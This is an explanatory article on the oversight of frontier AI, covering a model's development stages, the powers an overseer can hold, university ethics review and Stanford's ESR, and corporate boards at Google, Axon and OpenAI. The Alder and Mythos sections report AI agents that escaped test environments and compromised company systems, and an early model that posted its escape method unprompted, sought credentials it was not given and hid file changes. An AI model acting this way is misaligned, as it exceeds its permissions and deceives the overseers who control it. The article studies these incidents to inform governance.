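# Who should oversee advanced AI development: ethics committees, regulators and review before release

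## What has to be overseen, and what an overseer can do

Oversight of advanced AI means that people other than the builders check AI models and the companies that build them. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Only a few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for much of a model's life only their own staff can examine it. Proposals for changing this differ on who should do the checking (an ethics committee, a company board, an outside evaluator, a government institute or a regulator) and whether the checker should be able to stop anything.

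*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why frontier models are harder to regulate than other software. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance tends to rise smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills have jumped suddenly, and users keep discovering new ones after release. Second, safety after deployment is hard to guarantee, because people find ways round a model's refusals and because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on a context the developer never sees. Third, models spread, and many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one, because training a model costs far more than running it. A thief can also take a copy before the developer has released anything. The paper concludes that regulation has to cover development as well as sale.

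### The life of a model

Suppose a company plans to build a new frontier model called Alder. At this stage it decides how much computing power to buy, what data to use and which skills to aim for. Outsiders can roughly estimate the spending, but they can learn little from it about the models the computing will produce. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who holds authority over AI development, cites a press estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The company can still change everything about Alder, including whether to build it, though long contracts already put pressure on it to build something.

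During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called snapshots, and tests them. Outsiders see the snapshots and test results only if the developer invites them. The company can halt the run or delete the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Deleting them destroys Alder unless somebody has stolen a copy, but the company cannot undo what Alder has already done. Developers now train and test models as agents, which use software tools over many steps with little supervision and can reach systems outside the test. Between May and July 2026, agents in training and security evaluations at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance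 only after an audit in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly had set up a year earlier, judged in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping this incident gave no assurance of control over more capable agents.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company uses Alder for its own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how this differs from selling a product. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let the model write code on company servers, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, academic studies and press coverage, but they have no such evidence about an internal system. The company can withdraw Alder from its staff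 at once, but finding and reversing what Alder has contributed takes longer, because by then its code is in the company's systems and its output may be in the training data of the next model. If Alder were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend, that code and training data could preserve the fault after Alder was withdrawn.

In a limited release, the company gives Alder to chosen partners under contract. The partners, and perhaps government testers, can see how it behaves, and the company knows every customer and can cut any of them off. General release opens the model to everyone and brings by far the most scrutiny. The company can still add filters or withdraw Alder if it runs only on the company's servers, but nobody can do so once the weights are public. Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within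 a week users had posted them on several websites. Each stage therefore lets outsiders see more of Alder but makes it harder to undo what has happened.

The later stages can be dated for Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). A data leak revealed the model's existence in March, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and limited it to partners working on defensive cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The first model of this class for the general public, Fable 5, followed on 9 June, with filters that block answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and usually pass the question to a weaker model. An overseer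 who started work at general release would have started 105 days after Anthropic's staff began using a model of this class. Even the company's own promises are hard to check in that interval. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic probably had to publish such a discussion before 7 April, because its policy set a 30-day limit after some internal deployments.

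*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report based on more than two dozen sources, says both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. The claims about containment rest on unnamed sources, but there is other evidence that stronger models exist, since a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If companies do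 keep their best models internal, an overseer with power only over releases will have no say over those models.

Existing law covers this stage unevenly. Kwon and Casper compared the European, Californian and New York rules and a federal bill, and found that each could let internal systems escape the oversight its drafters intended. One remedy is to specify what companies must report. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose measurable items: the share of the company's internal computing that these models use, how long they run without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They propose that companies send sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties and publish only summaries, because full disclosure could help competitors or help a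 misaligned model evade its safeguards.

### The ladder of powers

An overseer may be able to see a problem without having the power to act on it. The powers it might hold range from giving an opinion that the developer may ignore to issuing an order that the developer must obey.

| Power | What the overseer can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion on plans or results | The whole decision, including whether to reply |
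| Test | Examine the model or its safeguards directly | Control over the decision, and often over which version the tester sees and for how long |
| Publish | Put findings before customers, investors and legislators | The decision, at some cost to its reputation |
| Delay | Hold back a training run, internal deployment or release for a set time or until the developer meets a condition | The decision, once the hold ends |
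| Refuse | Forbid the step | A chance to appeal, change the model or move the work elsewhere |
| Recall | Order the withdrawal of a model already in use | A chance to appeal; no order retrieves weights that others have copied |

Delay, refusal and recall are stop powers. Only a public authority can impose them on an unwilling company, for instance through licensing, which forbids an activity until the authority permits it. A company can also grant these powers by contract or give them to its own board.

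The lower powers can still change decisions. In Sweden a council of senior judges, the Lagrådet, gives its opinion on important bills before parliament votes. It cannot block a bill, but its opinion is public, so people can see when a government goes ahead despite the council's objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer this as a model for a body that would judge AI companies' accounts of who holds control. They also draw on the theory of responsive regulation, according to which recipients heed a warning only while they believe an order could follow. On their reading, in October 2026 outside evaluators of AI companies could ask, warn or publish, but nobody outside the companies could stop anything.

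The value of each power also depends on the stage at which it is used. Refusing a training run prevents everything that would have followed from it. Refusing a general release still lets the developer use the model internally, and a recall achieves little once outsiders have the weights.

### Expertise, independence and speed

Expertise means having the people, access and tools to judge the system independently. Staff and budget are a first measure, provided the staff counted can test a model and the budget covers the computing they need. Access matters as much, because a tester who sees only the public version, with its refusals in place, may learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

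An overseer is independent if it can reach and publish an unwelcome finding without losing its money, its appointment or its access. This can be measured by asking who pays the overseer, who appoints it and who can dismiss it. NASA requires strict independence for checks on software whose failure could kill astronauts, so a separate team does them, with its own managers and budget. By contrast, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars. Andersen signed the accounts, and both firms collapsed.

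Speed is the number of days between receiving the system or the documents and reaching a decision, compared with the time between new models. Rosenbacke and colleagues want two times published for every generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review that it had defined beforehand. They are concerned about what they call review debt, which builds up when a company starts the next model before anyone has properly assessed the open questions about the last one. They do not claim that checking must be quicker than building.

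Improving one of these can damage another, and the Mythos case shows how haste can make a review less thorough. Before opening the model to staff in February, Anthropic kept it out of its agentic tools for 24 hours while its own specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later reported that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. When a simulated user told one early version to break out of a secured test computer, it did so and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Others searched for passwords and access keys that the company had not given them, or hid changes they had made to files. Anthropic explained that the worst behaviour was rare and tended to arise in long sessions that the tests imitated poorly,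 and that the one-day limit had led reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures. The reviewers had about as much expertise and access as anyone could have, which suggests that an outside team would have done no better in the same day.

Independent oversight also takes longer, because an outside body has to obtain access, learn an unfamiliar system and hear the developer's objections. A company's own team can skip most of that. Requiring independence narrows the choice of staff too, since the people able to assess a frontier model have often worked, or will later work, for a company that builds one.

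This last difficulty leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, even without bribery. Anderljung and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of expertise. A regulator that knows much less than the companies has to rely on them to understand the risks, and its enforcement weakens. They suggest involving many interest groups in rulemaking, taking independent advice, rotating staff between roles, and imposing a "cooling-off" period before a former regulator may work for a regulated company. The last two have drawbacks, because staff who rotate build up less experience in each role, and limits on later employment deter some of the best candidates. The paper itself raises the same problem, since several of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. In a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and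 Trager call suspicion of such industry involvement "healthy".

### A test for claims of control

Companies and governments can easily describe an oversight arrangement that has never constrained anyone. To detect such arrangements, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a frontier system is under control should provide four things, and that an answer missing any of them should count as no answer. The first is the name of the person who owns the decision, not a committee or job title. The second is the date on which the arrangement took or will take effect. The third is a number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The fourth is a stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation, or an admission that neither has happened.

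Anthropic's 24-hour review does fairly well by this standard but still fails it. The review has a date and several numbers, and the hold was real, since staff could not use the model in their agentic tools until it ended. But Anthropic names only "research leadership" as having reviewed the recommendation. The hold also ended in approval, so it is no evidence that a refusal would have withstood commercial pressure.

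The test has limits, most of which its authors state. They call their proposals "a start, not a solution" and accept that none of the governance theories they draw on establishes that the measures would work. They present their list of fifty older institutions, from football referees to bank supervisors, as illustrations. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends. The numbers can also be misread, because frequent stops may mean a vigilant overseer or careless work earlier on.

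The test also covers only people and their authority, so a company could pass it and still release a dangerous model. A named person with full power to stop a system still needs to know that something is wrong. At OpenAI, the first signs were visible in May, but engineers did not understand them until July.

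## University ethics committees and Stanford's review of AI research

American universities already have committees that can stop research before it starts. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on human subjects. Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974 after the press exposed a study in Tuskegee, Alabama. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis there without telling them their diagnosis, and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. The Act required institutions seeking federal health research money to have review boards. It also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In 1991 federal agencies wrote these principles into a shared regulation known as the Common Rule.

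Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described the system to Congress for its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members from varied professions, including a scientist and a non-scientist. At least one member must have no other tie to the institution, and members may not review projects in which they have an interest. The researcher sends the board a protocol setting out every procedure, the consent form and anything else participants will see. Members check that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the benefits, that participants will give informed consent, and that their data will stay private. They can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it. University officials cannot overrule a refusal, and the board can later suspend a study it approved.

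### Why most AI development falls outside

University ethics boards have a deliberately narrow remit. When a board weighs risks against benefits under section 46.111(a)(2) of the federal regulations, it should leave aside the "possible long-range effects" of putting the findings to use, according to the text in East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval*. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. If a university team wants to test whether a chatbot can change voters' minds, the board will ask whether the experiment deceives or distresses the volunteers and who will see their answers, but not how a political campaign might use the chatbot if it works.

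One argument for this limit is that almost any research could eventually contribute to some harm, so a board free to consider every consequence could block almost anything. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the web page of a committee discussed below, concedes this but argues that somebody should still examine risks to society. However, *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that only the United States forbids its research ethics committees to consider such consequences.

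This clause never comes up for most AI research, because the research has no human subjects in the legal sense. Stanford University's *Human Subject* (2021) defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom" a researcher obtains information by dealing with them directly, or obtains private information that identifies them. A team that trains a model on public text and measures how well it writes code is studying the model. Contractors who rate the model's answers give the team information about the answers, and usually none about themselves. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that boards such as Stanford's treat research about an algorithm as outside the definition. If the developers of Alder, the imaginary frontier model of the previous section, ran an experiment on how volunteers respond to it, a board could protect those volunteers but could not consider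 whether anyone should build Alder.

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Separate rules require board approval for trials of new drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A company that builds a general-purpose model with its own money is subject to neither. Some companies have set up similar boards voluntarily. *Human participants in AI research*, a 2023 guide to research ethics, lists one at Microsoft Research from 2013 and one at Google DeepMind from 2019.

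### How well the boards work

In 2008 and 2009 GAO investigators tested the system undercover. They invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and a surgical implant for women, and sent the protocol to three commercial boards. Two asked for evidence that the investigators could not supply. One of these wanted the results of animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe", asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the study unanimously. It had accepted a false statement that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, had already cleared the implant. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance.

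The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* identified the third board as Coast IRB and reported that the investigators had based their implant on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market. Coast responded that it had discovered the fraud itself on 6 March 2009, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*. In April it announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

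The investigators also set up a board that consisted of a mailbox and a website advertising "Fast Approval!". The Department of Health and Human Services registered it. The department had three employees to process about 600 registrations and applications a month, and its officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information was true. After the board was registered, a real company asked the board to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery.

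GAO tested only three boards, too few to estimate a failure rate, and chose ones that required little paperwork. But the test shows that boards can reach opposite decisions on the same documents, and that a company free to choose its board can use one that approves. It also shows that careful reviewers can spot missing evidence of safety from emails and documents alone, as the two boards that objected did, although neither questioned the forged licence.

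There is evidence that review boards can be too hasty as well as too slow. Kutz cites a 1996 GAO report that some boards spent only one or two minutes on a review, and a 1998 finding by government inspectors that boards were reviewing too many protocols too quickly. Those findings are old, and there is little newer data on the quality of reviews. Boards independent of the institutions doing the research handled 48 percent of the investigational drug research in FDA data in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither of the two responsible agencies had ever assessed how well boards protect people, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it. One of the agencies aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, though the country has about 2,300 boards. Officials have since consulted experts on measuring effectiveness but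 have adopted no new measure, so anyone who proposes an IRB for AI is copying an institution whose effectiveness nobody has measured.

### Stanford's condition on funding

In 2020 a group of Stanford academics set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a committee to consider the risks that IRBs leave aside. They had no legal power to require the review, so they tied it to funding. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which awards grants to the university's researchers, agreed to withhold each grant until the applicants had completed the review.

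Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal. They first describe the project's main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then state principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. The organisers added the second part after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely.

HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends those it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from elsewhere. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, though the applicants never see the score. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases and decides which teams must reply. A chair handles the correspondence, partly so that panel members can stay anonymous to colleagues whose work they have criticised.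 The panel then recommends for or against funding, and HAI makes the decision. The panel stage takes one to two weeks.

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel required replies from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and three of those ten went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

Researchers on one of the large projects planned AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, which students the training data would represent, and whether software rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those most at risk of dropping out. The researchers agreed to design the tutor on the assumption that a teacher was in the room, test it on diverse groups of students and work with experts on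 educational equity. In another project, on sensing stress at work, the panel worried about employers spying on staff. The team's first reply dealt only with protecting the study's own data. After further discussion, the team promised to explain the privacy features of their design, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the risks in the 35 seed proposals by type. The second column below gives the number of proposals in which the researchers raised a risk themselves, and the third gives the number in which the panel added one they had missed.

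| Type of risk | Researchers' statements | Panel's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Consent, data security and other IRB matters | 14 | 6 |
| Affected people left out of design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel found at least one new risk in 26 of the 35 proposals, but suggested ways to reduce risks in only six. Some applicants noticed the imbalance. One medical researcher said the hard part was judging how much a concern mattered, and that the review had not helped with that.

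### What the survey could not show

The organisers surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37 percent of those whom the panel had not asked to respond during the review would do so only if required. Fifty-eight percent said the process had influenced the design of their project, but with so few replies the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 percent. Most respondents also favoured giving the panel power to reject proposals, but in interviews several engineers were wary of it. One feared that worries about what a project could become would stop researchers from asking important questions.

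The review's influence appeared more modest in the interviews. Of 16 researchers, four named a specific change they had made, including one who rebuilt a project on smart buildings around privacy. Six expected changes later because their work had barely begun, five saw none, and one said the review might have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know what respondents thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because of the review. A third of the project leaders did not answer. Those who did may have given favorable answers because they wanted another grant from the same institute. A researcher who sincerely reports being influenced may still produce something harmful. The study did not compare the finished work with similar projects that had no review, and only that comparison could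 show whether review made the work less harmful.

Conference peer review provides some evidence of what researchers do, as opposed to what they say. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference whose reviewers can flag ethical concerns. It found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, 153 had changes mainly to the wording, and only 76, or 17 percent, had changes to the methods or procedures in question. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected.

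The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect. It also covers review at the end of a project, when most of the work is finished, whereas the ESR reviews projects at the beginning and controls their funding. That supports Stanford's decision to review early. It is also a reason to check whether researchers keep their promises to a panel once the panel no longer has power over them.

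### What became of the review

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, covering over $67 million in research funds. Bias was a concern in 80 percent of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that others could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards than the team had offered. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry and other scientists, but found the existing guidance inadequate. They returned to the ESR for help, and it began to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

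The review is still a condition of HAI's seed grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 awards of up to $75,000, and each application must include a one-page ESR statement. Winners must submit a final report covering findings, impact, future plans and publications. The call does not list promises made to the panel among the report's topics, although Bernstein and colleagues had planned to follow up on those promises each year.

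The ESR has spread more easily within Stanford than to other institutions. The Stanford Daily reported in 2023 that researchers were asking for reviews that no funder required, and that the organisers had begun to expand beyond HAI. Stanford University (2023) said that several major technology companies were using the ESR as a model, but did not name them. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) gives Northeastern, Pittsburgh and Utah as examples of institutions with a pool of experts whom researchers can consult. The ESR was unusual in making funding depend on review, whereas researchers can skip these consultations without having funding withheld.

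The closest equivalent is the European Research Council's ethics review of the projects it funds. According to Waeiss and colleagues, the council writes researchers' commitments into the grant contract in complex cases. Because a funder can enforce a contract, these commitments are stronger than a promise to colleagues. Waeiss and colleagues, who include leaders of the ESR, think the main difficulty for all such schemes is expanding them. Reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a great deal of unpaid academic work, and overloaded panels may reduce the review to a checklist. They oppose giving the job to IRBs, which they consider overburdened and undertrained.

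### A committee for frontier AI

A frontier company could adopt the same arrangement. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that firms require a review before granting something every team needs, such as permission to hire. For a model like Alder, the natural choice would be computing time, which managers would release only after a committee had examined the training plan.

A growing caseload would be less of a problem for a committee reviewing very large AI training runs than for one at a university. A handful of companies start only a few such runs a year, so the committee could spend weeks on each without falling behind. It would also review each run before it starts, when a refusal prevents the most harm, and it could bring in knowledge that engineers lack. Stanford's panel drew on nine departments, from anthropology to medicine, which probably helps explain why it found new risks in most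 proposals.

Stanford's review, however, mainly found risks of bias, misuse and inequality. Loss of control over a system was not among the common concerns that HAI reported in 2024. That is understandable for small academic projects. A company's committee could recruit people who know the subject, but even they could not test a model that does not yet exist when they read the plans. Anthropic's specialists missed the worst behaviour of an early Mythos model even though they had access to the model, and no written plan would have revealed that behaviour.

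Defenders can reply that the committee has a different job from the testers. Testers can measure whether Alder can help someone make a poison, but deciding to train it on chemistry is a judgement about purposes, and the toxicity project shows that a plan alone can reveal a danger. The committee could also meet again when test results arrive, much as an IRB must approve any change to a protocol. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues for reviewing research afterwards as well as in advance, because advance approval has become a box to tick for some researchers. This reply is persuasive up to a point, but it makes the committee a partner for technical evaluators, and at its later meetings the committee would know only what they could tell it.

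A more basic objection is that these committees have no hold over private companies. Stanford's researchers accept the ESR because they want HAI's money, and those who dislike it can look for funding elsewhere. A company that sets up a committee to control its own computing budget can abolish it when a competitor gets ahead, and only a law would prevent that. Such a law is possible, since American drug companies already need an IRB's approval for trials they fund themselves, and China requires ethics committees for some AI work. But the power would then come from the regulator that enforced the law. The committee's value would depend on how well that regulator supervised it, and GAO's findings on inspections give reason to doubt that the supervision would be good.

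Even with a law, somebody has to choose the panel's members. At Stanford they are colleagues of the applicants, and HAI helped to pay for the ESR's work. The panel pressed researchers to change their plans, and one member wanted to veto several projects, but it recommended against none in the first year. HAI said in its 2024 evidence that the ESR informs the funder when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, but did not say how many times this had happened. The ESR has not yet published evidence that it meets the standard proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which requires a power to stop projects that somebody has used or tested.

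Adding outside members would make a committee less dependent on its host company, but it would not make the committee independent if the company could still pick them, as the 2009 test showed. Coast was independent of the company whose device it approved, but it needed clients, and it advertised the speed of its reviews. American institutions that need an IRB generally run their own or choose one. A public body could instead assign a committee to each AI company and set the fee, so a committee would not lose its next client by refusing to approve a training run.

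## Ethics boards and safety committees inside companies

AI companies have also set up their own boards and committees to question what they build. Google and Axon, a maker of Tasers and police cameras, recruited outside experts who could only advise. OpenAI and Anthropic gave legal powers to directors or trustees who have a duty to a public mission, not only to investors.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, break the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. They list options for each choice without recommending a single model, and warn that several boards had already failed.

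### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders it had chosen. They were to meet four times that year and give opinions on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google did not have to follow their advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council before it had met and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

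Axon's board, set up in 2018, lasted longer. Its members included academics, civil liberties lawyers and people with police experience, who advised on products under development and could publish their views. In 2019 they advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. The company gave up little by agreeing, since the board objected mainly because the technology was not yet reliable enough.

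The board's next major objection came in spring 2022, when members voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, a use he had not put to the board. Members objected in public, partly because the plan involved constant surveillance of schools. On 5 June Smith paused the project, and the next day nine members announced they were resigning. Axon later set up a new advisory council with a different remit.

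Smith announced a more ambitious version of the plan despite the vote, but the public row probably helped to stop the project. Advisers who can publish therefore have some influence even when the company ignores their advice. However, they can carry out a threat to resign only once, and the company can then choose their replacements.

### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had about as much legal power as a board can have. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and the business's investors had no vote on who sat on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

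Some of the background emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the company to court. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that he had been considering his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

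Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The new directors included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who expected "very large benefits" from AI (Fortune, 2023).

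This episode is weak evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because a law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. It does show that although the directors had the votes to remove Altman, they depended on employees who accounted for most of the company's value and could leave. Opposition from Google's employees had also ended that company's council, though they objected to one of its members rather than to a decision it had made. Dismissing Altman also put the whole company at risk, when the directors might have wanted only to delay one product or get better information.

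### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member. In September he left, and the committee gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had kept his seat after voting to dismiss Altman. OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on the evaluations of major models, and that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit extended beyond catastrophic risks to "the entire swath of safety and security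 issues", which could include harm to chatbot users' mental health.

The committee became more than an internal arrangement when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan because state attorneys general supervise charities. Both agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives more detail.

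Under these terms the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On such matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

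Under other terms, Kolter may not be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, the nonprofit's board also had to have a second member who was not on the company's board. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before materially changing the committee's authority.

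Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, quotes this testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour. A named chair and two delays described under oath largely meet the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, who look for a stopping power that somebody has used. But OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance may mean that managers respect the committee, or that its requests have not yet cost the company much.

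The audit is more critical of the committee's capacity. Its members are part-time directors, and the auditors found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The California agreement appears to let the nonprofit's board insist on more help, so if the committee lacks staff, that may be because the board has not asked for them. Apart from Kolter, every member of that board also sat on the company's board when the audit appeared in September 2026, which may make such a request less likely. Two directors who had joined in July ran companies that were significant customers of OpenAI.

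The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, exposed another limit. A power to halt releases would not have prevented it, because the models were still in training and testing. According to the audit, responders at OpenAI linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about these events at the time. The approval right might cover decisions made during training and testing, but OpenAI has not published the contract. It said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

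OpenAI then delayed or paused work several times. In August it delayed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back certain larger runs for longer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It restarted its large training run on 28 August, after introducing stricter security requirements. On 28 September it postponed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. The head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

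These delays show that a company can hold back a commercially important model. But neither OpenAI's account nor NPR's report mentions the committee. It may have pressed for the delays in private or accepted what managers had already decided. A committee that never has to overrule anyone may be working well, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that follows management.

In September the OpenAI Foundation strengthened the committee by appointing Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, the nonprofit now has the second separate director that the attorneys general wanted. His career also shows how few people are qualified for this work. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's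 Long-Term Benefit Trust, and he advises the US government's AI testing institute. The Foundation says he will take no part in the institute's matters involving OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

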